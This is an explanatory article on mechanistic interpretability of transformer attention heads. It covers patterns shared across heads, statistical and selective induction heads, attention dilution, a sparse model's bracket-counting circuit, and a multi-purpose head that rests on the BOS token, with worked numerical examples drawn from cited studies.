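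In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team described a later toy model that fits the name better. They generated random attention patterns and OV weights for five "true" heads, then trained a mixing matrix to compress the five into two and reproduce their combined output. The five heads formed a regular geometric figure much like those that features form in toy models of ordinary superposition. When the OV weights were dense instead of sparse, the signs of superposition mostly disappeared. However, the model is given its attention patterns and adds them linearly, with no softmax afterwards, so nothing in the two mixed heads competes for attention. It shows that patterns can share heads when they rarely interfere, which is separate from blocking. Researchers have since looked for sharing in trained language models. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reports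 significant evidence of it, and He, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to undo it by training a replacement layer of thousands of narrower heads.

### When the answer depends on two earlier tokens

In 2023, Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe studied the reverse case, which they called OV-coherent. In their task, the current token is always the same, and the correct output depends on a combination of two earlier tokens.

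The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. In noise sequences, the context and the next number are random draws from 5 to 11, so there is nothing to learn. In signal sequences, the last token is 0 and exactly two of the tokens before it are between 1 and 4. These two tokens determine the next number, regardless of their order. There are ten possible pairs, including doubles, and each has its own output. For example, a 1 and a 4 lead to 3, two 3s lead to 7, and a 3 and a 4 lead to 8.

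Greenspan and Wynroe trained a one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions each, and no MLP or layer normalisation. Every token had a separate direction in the embedding. The model reached perfect accuracy, and its heads had learned to rank the signal tokens in opposite orders. Head 0 ranked them 2, 3, 4, 1, and head 1 ranked them 1, 4, 3, 2. From the final 0, each head gave nearly all its attention to the highest-ranked token present. When the input contained two different signal tokens, each head therefore attended mainly to a different one, so the model got information from both.

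The order of preference also carries information about tokens that the head isn't reading. If head 0 attends to a 3, the text can't contain a 2, because the 2 would have taken the attention. Head 0 can therefore leave out the pair (2,3) when it reads a 3. In tidied form, the heads raise the outputs for these pairs:

| Token that gets the attention | Head 0 raises | Head 1 raises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (1,4) |
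| 2 | (1,2), (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | (2,2) |
| 3 | (1,3), (3,3), (3,4) | (2,3), (3,3) |
| 4 | (1,4), (4,4) | (2,4), (3,4), (4,4) |

For every possible input, the two heads' lists have exactly one pair in common, and it is the right one.

Take the sequence 7, 4, 10, 3, 0. Suppose that in each head, every step down the order of preference lowers the score by 5, noise tokens score far lower still, and full attention raises each listed output by 5. Head 0 then gives the 3 a weight of 0.993 and the 4 a weight of 0.007, and head 1 swaps these two weights.

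| Pair | Output | From head 0 | From head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | 8 | 4.97 | 4.97 | 9.93 |
| (3,3) | 7 | 4.97 | 0.03 | 5.00 |
| (4,4) | 9 | 0.03 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| (1,3) | 2 | 4.97 | 0 | 4.97 |
| (2,4) | 6 | 0 | 4.97 | 4.97 |

Output 8's logit is nearly 5 higher than each rival's, which gives it odds of about 140 to 1 over each. Neither head could have singled it out alone, since head 0 gives outputs 2, 7 and 8 about equal logits. The trained weights are messier than this. For instance, head 0 slightly raises a few outputs that don't fit the token it reads, perhaps to offset a bias in head 1.

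### A simpler algorithm for the same task

A commenter on the write-up objected that the task doesn't need any of this, and gave a solution with one head and no blocking. The head attends equally to the two signal tokens. Each token raises the outputs for the four pairs that contain it, by 3 for the double and by 2 for each of the others, and the two tokens' effects add. On a 3 and a 4, the pair (3,4) gets 4, (3,3) and (4,4) get 3, and no other pair gets more than 2. On two 3s, (3,3) gets 6 and the next best pairs get 4. The head's attention weights of 0.5 halve these totals, but multiplying all the increases by 10 would put the right answer ahead by 5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

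The commenter also questioned the word "superposition", which usually means that a model stores more things than it has dimensions, so that no linear transformation can separate them. By that definition, one computation spread over two components isn't superposition. The commenter thought the same objection applied to Anthropic's first toy model, and speculated that the researchers had gone wrong by continuing to think of a one-layer model as a set of skip-trigrams. The additive solution needs only a table with 16 nonzero entries, even though ten skip-trigrams seem like too many for two heads.

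In a late reply, one of the two researchers largely accepted this and said they were less impressed by the work in retrospect. They had found the one-head solution on paper before training anything. In defence of the result, they noted that training still tended to produce the reversed orders when the model had two heads wide enough for the simpler method. Two heads also solved the task perfectly when each had only one dimension, which is too small for the commenter's table, and the researcher thought this solution did depend on the order of preference.

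The second point is weaker than it looks, because addition can work even in heads that narrow. Give the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 the values 0, 1, 4 and 6. All ten pairs then have different averages. One head attends equally to the two signal tokens, so it reads off their average $v$, and adds $2mv$ to the logit of the pair whose average is $m$. The other head always attends to the final 0 and adds $-m^2$. The total is

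$$2mv - m^2 = v^2 - (v-m)^2$$

which is highest for the pair whose average matches. Each head writes along a single direction, and neither blocks anything. This doesn't show that training finds such a solution. It is suggestive, though, that Greenspan and Wynroe sometimes saw heads that split their attention among the signal tokens, and only when the heads had fewer than three dimensions. They found those models much harder to interpret.

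Nobody disputes that the orders are reversed in the five-dimensional model. The commenter explained this by saying that narrow heads store the additive table with some error, and that opposite specialisations let the errors cancel. That isn't entirely convincing, since a table with four rows fits into four dimensions. But the two OV tables may still add up to something like the commenter's table, as the commenter thought from looking at the plots.

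Overwriting the trained model's attention weights so that both heads give 0.5 to each signal token, while leaving the OV circuits alone, would help settle the dispute. Most answers should survive if the commenter is right, but many should fail if the heads use blocking to get information about the rest of the text. In the tidied table, equal attention to a 3 and a 4 leaves (3,3), (3,4) and (4,4) tied, because for each token the two heads together raise a double twice as much as a mixed pair. Addition works only if the double gets more than a mixed pair but less than twice as much. The result therefore depends on the size of the trained entries, and neither side reported running the test.

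### Gated attention blocks

If several heads share a pattern, it may be possible to train a replacement in which each pattern has its own head. Chris Mathwin and colleagues tried this on the OV-incoherent task in *Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from a 2023 research training programme.

Their main example is a one-layer model with four heads and five patterns, from "0 ... 1, then 6" to "0 ... 5, then 10". They removed heads in different combinations and checked whether the model still gave the right completion the highest logit. Four of the patterns each depended on a single head. The fifth, "0 ... 4, then 9", was spread over all four heads.

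They then trained a new attention block to reproduce the old block's outputs from the same inputs. It has twice as many heads, and each head has a gate between its QK and OV circuits. For head $h$, the model computes one number $q_i^h$ from the current position and one number $k_j^h$ from each earlier position. The gate is their product, clamped to lie between 0 and 1:

$$g_{ij}^h = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ q_i^h k_j^h)\bigr)$$

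The head multiplies each attention weight by the matching gate before the OV circuit uses it. Because the gate acts after the softmax, closing it on one token doesn't increase the attention weights on the others. A gated head can therefore ignore a token without a distractor.

Training minimises the error in the outputs plus a sparsity penalty. For each pair of positions, the penalty combines the gates of all the heads:

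$$\Bigl(\sum_h (g_{ij}^h)^{0.6}\Bigr)^{1/0.6}$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, about 1.59 for two half-open gates, which let through the same total, and about 3.17 for two fully open gates. It is therefore lowest when a single head moves the information between two positions. Mathwin and colleagues also fixed the scale of the value and output weights, because otherwise all the gates could become tiny while larger weights compensated.

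In the new block, each of the five patterns depended on one head. The block still predicted 9 for "0 ... 4" with any or all of the heads removed except the one that held this pattern. The method also worked on two smaller trained models, one with two heads and three patterns and the other with three heads and four patterns. It worked too on models with weights set by hand to share patterns as shown in the first table in this section.

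The gates' contribution to this is less clear. An ordinary block with eight heads also has room for five patterns, and Mathwin and colleagues did not compare theirs extensively with such a block or with a gated one that had no penalty. They chose the strength of the penalty separately for each model. The block learned nothing if the penalty was too strong, and a penalty that was too weak left the patterns shared. Some of the extra heads seemed to do nothing, though they might have reduced the output error in ways the tests didn't detect.

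The new block matches the old block's outputs, but Mathwin and colleagues did not check closely whether it computes them in the same way. They also didn't work out the original models' mechanism, but they noticed that those heads often did not attend fully to the shared source token. If an original model used something like a prediction and its cancellation, the gated block would have replaced that with five separate lookups. It would then describe well which patterns the model has learned, but give a poor account of how they interact.

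Mathwin and colleagues did not test the penalty on the OV-coherent task, and it may do little there because it discourages two heads from reading the same token, while Greenspan and Wynroe's heads read different tokens unless the pair is a double. A commenter pointed out that the penalty compares heads only within one layer, so it cannot separate a pattern shared between layers. The commenter also noted that some tasks need two heads on the same token because the information is too large for one head. The penalty would be the same whether three such tasks each had their own pair of heads or shared three heads in overlapping pairs. Mathwin and colleagues had not yet tried the method on a language model, where there is no list of the true patterns to check the result against.

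## Several matches at once in small models that copy and count

In the toy models above, training stored each pattern, such as "0 ... 1, then 4", in the weights. An induction head instead copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. If that token has occurred several times with different continuations, those continuations compete for the head's attention.

### Counting matches or picking one

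In the text "A B A C A B A", the model has to predict what follows the last A. The tokens directly after the earlier As are B, C and B. If the induction head gives these three the same score and everything else a far lower one, each gets a third of the attention. B then gets two thirds in total and C gets one third, which matches how often each has followed A so far. The division in the softmax produces these frequencies, so the head has no separate part that counts.

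Copying changes logits, so these shares do not directly become probabilities. If full attention raises a copied token's logit by $w$, B's logit ends up $w/3$ above C's. With $w = 6$, B is about 7.4 times as likely as C, although it has appeared only twice as often. Setting $w$ to 2.08 gives the correct ratio of 2 to 1. With the same $w$, a 3 to 1 split of attention produces odds of 2.8 to 1, but a 9 to 1 split produces only 5.3 to 1, so the head would understate strong regularities.

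The split changes quickly if some matches score higher than others. A head might favour recent matches, or matches where the token before A is also the same:

| Text | Scoring rule | Scores of the three matches | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A C A | all equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A B A B A C A | each later match scores 2 more | 0, 2, 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| X A B Y A C X A B Y A | all equal | 0, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
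| X A B Y A C X A B Y A | 4 more if the token before A also matches | 0, 4, 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

In the second and fourth rows, C gets nearly all the attention even though it is the rarer continuation. Against $m$ ordinary matches, a match with a bonus of $b$ gets a share of $e^b/(e^b+m)$, so it outweighs all of them together once $b$ exceeds $\ln m$. This threshold is only 0.69 for two ordinary matches and 4.6 for a hundred.

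### Learning to count in random Markov chains

Equal scores are the right choice when every earlier match is equally informative. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such data, using Markov chains, random processes where the next token depends only on the current one. Each training sequence came from its own chain and had 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of two or three. For each current token, the researchers picked the probabilities of the next token uniformly at random. The model therefore couldn't store the probabilities in its weights and had to estimate them from the sequence.

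Suppose token $i$ has already had $N_i$ successors, of which $c_{ij}$ were token $j$, and the vocabulary has $k$ tokens. The best estimate of the probability that $j$ comes next is then essentially

$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

For "A B A C A B A" this gives 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for another A. The pure frequencies are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, but three observations are too few to rule out A following itself. After 30 observations in the same proportions, the estimates are 64%, 33% and 3%, so the difference matters mainly early in a sequence.

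Two-layer attention-only models came close to the best possible loss. At the end of training, their attention patterns matched the basic induction circuit, and the second layer attended to the tokens that followed every earlier copy of the current token. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. They also constructed weights by hand, with one head per layer, to show that the architecture can compute the pair frequencies. Their construction outputs probabilities, while the training loss takes logits, but they report that a linear correction gets close to the optimal loss in practice. Their evidence about the trained models comes from attention patterns and from comparing the models' predictions with those of known strategies, and they did not report ablating the heads.

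*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises this line of work for assuming unlimited training data and for not exploring how well the model handles a change in the distribution of chains. The first criticism is fair, since every sequence came from a fresh chain. The second seems too strong, because Edelman and colleagues measured the loss on two other distributions, including one where each token was independent of the previous one.

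The models learned in stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then moved to a unigram strategy, which predicts each token according to how often it has occurred in the sequence. On "A B A C A B A" this strategy favours another A, since A makes up four of the seven tokens, even though A has never followed A. The loss stayed near the unigram level for a long time, then dropped suddenly to near the optimum. As it dropped, the models' predictions moved from the unigram strategy towards the bigram strategy, which uses the frequencies of pairs. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the final drop came at different times.

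One-layer models never performed better than the unigram level, even with MLPs or eight times as much training. When the next token depended on the previous two, models with three heads in each layer learned single-token, pair and triple statistics in that order. Models with a single head performed no better than pair statistics allow.

### Whether the simpler solution delays the better one

We can't tell from the order of the stages whether the unigram strategy slows later learning, helps it, or has no effect. To find out, Edelman and colleagues varied the training data for chains with two tokens. At one extreme, the next token had almost the same probabilities whatever the current token was, so single-token frequencies contained nearly all the useful information. At the other extreme, both tokens had nearly the same probability of repeating. Each token then makes up about half of the text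 in the long run, so its frequency is useless for prediction, even if the two tokens almost always alternate.

They tested all the models on the original distribution of chains. Those trained on data with useless single-token frequencies learned much faster and skipped the long plateau. This is good evidence that useful single-token frequencies delay learning, but the altered data may also have given the models a stronger signal about pairs. In that data, both tokens have nearly the same probability of repeating, so every pair helps to estimate what is almost a single number, whereas each pair in the original data helps to estimate only one of two unrelated numbers.

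A calculation on a simplified model also supports the delay. The model has one adjustable number for each distance the first layer can look back, and a table for how strongly the second layer links the current token to each earlier one. The unigram solution puts all the weight on distance 0 and links all tokens equally. The bigram solution puts the weight on distance 1 and links only identical tokens.

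On the original data, the first training step raises the weight on distance 0 the most, which favours the unigram solution. It also strengthens links between identical tokens about four times as much as links between different ones. Distance 1 overtakes distance 0 only on the second step, because looking back one token isn't useful until the second layer has begun to match identical tokens. On data where single-token frequencies are useless, the large increase in the weight on distance 0 disappears.

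The simplified model has no softmax, so the delay in this calculation comes from the order in which the two layers learn, not from blocking inside a head. In experiments, the model also spent little or no time at the unigram stage, unlike the transformers it was meant to explain. Edelman and colleagues therefore say only that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one.

The calculation did make the surprising prediction that, on the way to the bigram solution, the first layer would come to favour all odd distances, although only distance 1 is useful. In this two-token setting, chains that tend to repeat and chains that tend to alternate push the weights on odd distances in the same direction, but their pushes on even distances are opposed and largely cancel. Edelman and colleagues saw this preference for odd distances in a real two-layer transformer shortly before its final drop in loss.

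### Which match a language model picks

In ordinary text, some earlier matches are much more informative than others. To isolate this problem, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, built sequences of random tokens by repeating a few chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. The token c comes right before a in the second chunk but right before b in the third, so a head that attends equally to everything that has followed c cannot predict well.

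Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all learned to predict these sequences from the context. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely impaired the largest, whereas removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

Saanum and colleagues found two kinds of induction head in the same models. "Static" heads, in earlier layers, did the counting and spread their attention over all continuations. "Adaptive" heads, in later layers, attended mostly to continuations from the right context. The same contrast appeared in English text. One prompt describes seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then mentions the Alamo again and ends with "San". A static head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model divided its attention about equally between "Antonio" and "Francisco", while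 an adaptive head favoured "Antonio".

To see how an adaptive head selects the match with the right context, they removed a previous-token head in the layer just below it. The adaptive head still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it lost almost all of its preference for the right context. In the table above, this is like removing the bonus of 4, which leaves the scores equal. Presumably other heads still supplied the basic match. A head that attends only to the previous token can carry information about a longer prefix, because earlier layers may already have written it into that token's residual stream.

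*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) finds that induction heads in the language model Llama2-7b attend most strongly to a repeated item when the surrounding wording matches too. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, study a harder task, in which the model must infer from the text which earlier tokens the next one depends on. They construct a three-layer transformer that does this and prove that its predictions approach the maximum-likelihood solution as the text gets longer.

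In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured how much extra attention longer matches receive across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using passages from four novels. Of the 107 heads that clearly responded to a one-token match, 101 gave more attention to longer matches. By one of his measures, pooled over heads, an earlier occurrence drew 1.72 times the baseline attention when one token matched, 3.80 times when two did and 6.08 times when three did. Going from one token to two multiplied the attention by about 2.2, which corresponds to a score bonus of about 0.8. This is well short of winner-take-all, though an average over heads can hide individual heads that favor longer matches much more strongly.

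Simple rules capture only part of how these heads choose. Oskin selected 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token and tested how well copying the token after the attended occurrence predicted the model's next token. Rules that chose the occurrence from the text alone, such as taking the latest one or the one with the most common successor, gave a little over half the improvement that the heads did. A rule that chose the occurrence with the longest matching prefix agreed with the heads about half the time. Among some cases where this rule and the heads disagreed and the heads were right, the occurrence the heads attended to usually had no matching token before it. The heads must therefore respond to something other than exact repetition, perhaps similarity in topic or meaning, although the comparison doesn't identify what.

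### When weak matches outweigh a strong one

A head that favours the best match can still fail if there are enough poor ones. If one token scores $g$ higher than each of $n$ competitors, its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g+n} = \frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-g}}$$

This loss of attention to many weaker competitors is called dilution.

How much harm this does depends on what the weak matches promote. Suppose a strong match continues with B and leads each weak match by 4, and full attention raises a copied token's logit by 20. The weak matches might each have a different continuation, or they might all continue with C:

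| Weak matches | Share of the strong match | Push on B | Push on each rival, if all differ | Push on C, if all continue with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | +16.9 | +0.31 | +3.1 |
| 55 | 0.50 | +10.0 | +0.18 | +10.0 |
| 500 | 0.10 | +2.0 | +0.04 | +18.0 |

With 500 different continuations, the head still promotes B most, but by a small enough margin for another component to override. If the weak matches all continue with C, about 55 of them are enough to overtake B, even though each has less than 2% of the strong match's weight.

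To keep a share $c$ of the attention, the strong token needs a lead of at least

$$g = \ln n + \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

For a 90% share, the lead must be 4.5 against 10 competitors, 6.8 against 100 and 9.1 against 1,000. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for a group of equally strong tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that a finite vocabulary keeps a transformer's scores within fixed bounds, so a trained model can't raise its lead without limit. Dilution therefore eventually occurs in any head that attends to the whole text, though the result doesn't establish the length at which a particular model will start making mistakes.

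One remedy is to replace the softmax. "Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention" analyses α-entmax, which gives exactly zero attention to tokens whose scores fall far enough below the highest. With α = 2, a token that scores 1 higher than every other token gets all the attention, however many others there are.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the reason models struggle to find the right document as the number of documents in the context grows. One of the remedies it studies multiplies all scores by $s \ln N$, where $N$ reflects the size of the collection and $s$ starts at 0.43. A lead of $g$ then becomes $s\,g\ln N$, so against $N$ equal competitors the strong token's share is

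$$\frac{1}{1+N^{\,1-sg}}$$

With the rescaling, the right token's share rises as the collection grows if its lead $g$ is above $1/s$, or about 2.3. A lead of 3 gives it 88% against 1,000 competitors and 98% against a million. With a lead of 2, the share still falls from 28% to 13%, so the rescaling helps only if the model already separates the right token from the rest by enough.

### A circuit that averages over brackets

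In the cases so far, dilution interferes with a head that is supposed to pick something out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a model that uses a head with evenly spread attention as part of its method, and they worked out from the circuit how the model would fail. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, they froze as many components as possible at their average activation and kept the few that the task needed. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss.

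One task was to close a Python list with "]" if it was flat and "]]" if it was nested. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of "[" writes to three channels of the residual stream, which act as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 has a query close to zero and nearly constant keys, so all tokens get about the same score. The head averages the bracket signal over the text and writes the result to a single channel, whose size represents nesting depth.
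3. A head in layer 4 uses that depth as its query. Its ordinary tokens compete with an attention sink, a learned term in the softmax denominator that takes attention without contributing any output. In a flat list the sink wins and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list the ordinary tokens win, and the head raises "]]".

The first of these heads measures how common opening brackets are in the text so far, which only approximates nesting depth. It doesn't subtract closing brackets or check whether a bracket belongs to the current list. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that an unmatched "[" earlier in the text would make a flat list look nested, and that a very long nested list would look flat because the average falls as tokens accumulate.

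Invented numbers show how both failures arise. Suppose the layer 4 score is 200 times the average and the sink's score is 15, and treat the ordinary tokens as a single competitor for simplicity:

| Input | "[" tokens | All tokens | Average | Attention that escapes the sink | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.7% | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | 99.3% | "]]", correct |
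| Flat list after a stray "[" | 2 | 22 | 0.091 | 96% | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.7% | "]", wrong |

Both failures occurred in the trained model. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made it close a flat list with "]]". On long nested lists, the full model wrongly predicted "]", and the errors varied with the size of the depth channel. Correctly predicting behavior on unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for a circuit than fitting the task it was extracted from, since a mistaken account could easily fit the original examples.

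The three-step description leaves out attention in layer 3, which amplifies the depth channel, and a late MLP, which helps turn the result into logits. Gao and colleagues treated these parts as redundant and rescaled the remaining signals to compensate. To check the layer 3 contribution, they replaced it with a linear function of the layer 2 output, which raised the model's overall loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the mechanism on their task examples, but acknowledge that freezing components at their average is not a perfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

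Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't specific to sparse training, which seems right. But the dense models may not contain the same circuit, because any head that averages over the text, or whose lead over its competitors is too small, would become less reliable as the list grew.

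## One head that follows several patterns in a four-layer model

Some attention heads have more than one rule for where to attend, unlike an induction head, which has one rule even when several earlier matches compete under it. A well-documented example is head 1.4 in a small model that Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, trained on web text and Python code. The model has four attention layers and no MLPs. Head 1.4 is head 4 of layer 1, and both numbers start from zero, so it is in the second layer.

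### Completing a docstring

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, looked for text that this model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model did. They chose docstrings, the descriptions that programmers put under the first line of a Python function. In one common style, each of the function's arguments gets its own line. Simplified, one of their examples looks like this:

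```
def f(self, load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: ...
    :param size: ...
    :param
```

The next word should be "files", and the model got about 75% of such cases right. It could do this by finding "size" in the definition and predicting the argument after it, or by counting the lines and predicting the third argument. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly sure it did both. To isolate the first method, they added extra names to the definition so that counting lines would give the wrong answer. The model still picked the right name in 56% of these cases, compared with 17% for a random guess.

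They traced the circuit with activation patching, using copies of the text in which random words replaced some of the argument names. They measured how far each patch narrowed the right answer's lead over the best wrong one. The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. At the comma after "size" in the definition, head 1.4 attends to "size" and copies it to the comma's position. Head 2.0 carries it on to the next argument, "files". The vector at "files" now contains the information that "size" came just before.
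2. At the last "param", head 1.4 attends to "size" in the docstring, because that word followed an earlier "param". This is ordinary induction, and it brings "size" to the position where the model has to make its prediction.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the two copies of this information, attend from the last "param" to "files" in the definition, and raise its logit.

In the first step, head 1.4 behaves like a previous-token head, though it often spreads its attention over the last few tokens. In the second step, it is an induction head. In the final match, heads 3.0 and 3.6 attend to all the arguments and give the right one only about twice as much attention as each of the others, a lead of about 0.7 in attention score.

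When Heimersheim and Janiak kept only the eight heads they considered part of the circuit and replaced the outputs of all the others, the model was right 42% of the time. Keeping three more heads raised this to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56% to 72%.

### Two matches for the same head

Before the last line, the word "param" occurs twice, followed first by "load" and then by "size". Head 1.4 attends more to the later match, "size", whereas a head that scored all matches equally would split its attention between the two.

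It gets information about order from head 0.4, in the first layer, which gives nearly constant scores. BOS has the highest score, and its share of the attention shrinks as the text grows because more tokens compete with it. If the exponential of its score is 20 times that of any other token's, BOS gets half the attention when there are 20 other tokens and a third when there are 40. This dilution made bracket counting unreliable in the previous section, but here it indicates how far into the text a position is.

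Heimersheim and Janiak tested this by swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at "load" and "size" in the docstring, which reversed head 1.4's preference. Swapping the two words' position embeddings, which seemed the more obvious source of the information, hardly changed the preference.

### What decides between the two rules

To test when head 1.4 follows each rule, Heimersheim and Janiak used short sequences of the form BOS, S, A, B, C, S, where A, B and C are different words. From the second S, a pure induction head would attend to A, and a pure previous-token head would attend to C.

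| Token used as S | Where head 1.4 attends from the second S |
|---|---|
| "param" | mostly A |
| new line with six spaces | mostly A |
| "," | itself and the few tokens before it |
| "=" | the few tokens before it, and itself somewhat less |
| most other words, such as "lemon" | BOS |

The current token strongly influences where the head attends but doesn't fully determine it. If the third word, C, is replaced by an equals sign, the head switches from the nearby tokens to A, even though S is still a comma. Heimersheim and Janiak think this helps with default values, as in "size=None, files=", where the token just before the comma is a value, not the argument's name. Since a token's embedding doesn't depend on its neighbours, head 1.4 must be using information that first-layer heads have added.

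### Five million rows of attention

Docstrings are a narrow kind of text, so in a 2023 follow-up study Janiak and two colleagues drew 5,000 prompts at random from the model's training data and recorded where head 1.4 attended from every position. This gave them about 5 million rows, each the full set of attention weights from one position.

They sorted the rows automatically by a few simple behaviours, and assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The most common behaviour was attention to a few preceding tokens. Rows they called inactive, which attended to BOS or the end-of-sequence token, came next, along with rows that fitted no category. Some rows mixed previous-token attention with induction.

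About 87% of the rows remained unclassified for two tokens, a new line followed by three spaces and a new line followed by seven. When the researchers looked at examples, they often saw the head attend from one indented new line to an earlier one with a bigger indentation. They had not written a rule for this pattern, and they believe it accounts for most of the unclassified rows at those two tokens. In one example, the head seemed to attend from the word "width" to recent arithmetic operations. The unclassified share therefore depends partly on which behaviours the researchers defined in advance, and their list of behaviours is probably incomplete.

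### Removing one behaviour at a time

Janiak and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depended on these behaviours. They wrote sets of similar code prompts, each set designed to bring out one of three behaviours, and redirected all of head 1.4's attention at a single position to BOS. They left the head unchanged at every other position.

The table compares the model's predictions before and after the change at the position where the behaviour occurs:

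| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct token ranked first, before | After | Mean probability of correct token, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Attention to a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Attention to previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Sending the attention to BOS at any other position in the induction prompts lowered the probability of the correct token by less than 5 percentage points. In the other two sets, the effect at other positions was negligible. So the model relied on head 1.4 for three different things, at least in these prompts. In the previous-token prompts, something else also supported the answer, because the correct token usually still ranked first even though its probability fell by more than half.

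The size of these effects is weak evidence about ordinary text, because the researchers built each set from one template, mostly by changing variable names, and chose templates on which the behaviour was clear. The results show that each behaviour can matter a great deal, but not how often it does.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that training favours a head with several uses because it saves parameters. They write that they made no meaningful progress on finding what determines which behaviour the head shows.

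In the sequence with two commas, A is a valid induction match but gets little attention. Either the nearby tokens block it, or the query at the comma gives induction matches a low score to begin with. Both studies rely mainly on attention weights, which may not distinguish these explanations. Raw attention scores would narrow down the possibilities.

### Resting on BOS

At words like "lemon", head 1.4 seems to have nothing to do, but its attention weights still have to add up to 1. Invented scores show how BOS can take up the slack. Suppose BOS always scores 5, and consider just one induction match and one neighbouring token besides:

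| Situation | Score of match | Score of neighbour | Weight of match | Weight of neighbour | Weight of BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction applies | 9 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Previous-token rule applies | 2 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Both apply | 9 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Neither applies | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

BOS works like a threshold here. The head needs no separate switch to turn itself off, because BOS wins whenever no pattern scores higher.

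Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, studied this resting state in a toy task they call Bigram-Backcopy. The text uses 64 different characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities based on how often pairs of letters occur in Shakespeare. But "t", "e" and the space are trigger tokens, and after each one the text repeats the character just before it. For example, if "h" comes before "e", the next character is "h" again.

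Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head and an MLP on such text. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character and copied it, so they call it active there. At all other characters, the head was dormant, with most of its attention on BOS, and the MLP predicted the next character from the current one. Setting the head's output to zero made the copying worse than a random guess and left the other predictions unchanged. Without the MLP, the model could still copy to some extent but predicted close to chance after non-trigger characters.

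### Why BOS must write almost nothing

Attention to BOS only switches the head off if BOS has little to contribute. Guo and colleagues make this precise in a simplified version of their model. At a character that isn't a trigger, suppose the MLP already gives the right probabilities. BOS has a score of $\alpha$, and the $n$ other tokens have a score of 0. The head then changes the logit of character $k$ by

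$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + M_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+n}$$

where $\beta_k$ is how much BOS would raise that logit at full attention, $M_k$ is how often $k$ has occurred, and $\xi_k$ is how strongly the head copies $k$. Unless this change is the same for every character, it spoils a correct prediction.

Suppose 10 of 100 earlier tokens are the letter "a" and the copying strength is 20. If BOS scores no higher than the other tokens, the head adds about 2 to the logit of "a", which makes its odds about seven times too high relative to a character whose logit the head doesn't change. If BOS scores 10, the head adds only 0.009. But BOS then gets over 99% of the attention, so its own effect on the logits is applied almost in full. If that effect included raising "a" by 2, the same error would return after every ordinary character.

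Training raises the score for BOS when BOS writes little, because a higher score reduces the damage from the other tokens. When BOS has most of the attention, the damage comes mainly from what it writes, so training reduces that. Guo and colleagues calculate that the score should keep growing as half the natural logarithm of training time, or by about 1.15 for each tenfold increase. In the one-layer transformer, the score kept rising long after the model had learned the task. It grew about logarithmically between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, then faster, and levelled off at around 100,000.

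In the simplified model, large attention to BOS isn't strictly necessary. BOS could instead write the exact opposite of what leaks through from the other tokens, which works at any score. However, the calculation treats the counts $M_k$ as fixed. In real text they vary between passages, so a fixed output from BOS cannot cancel the leakage in every passage.

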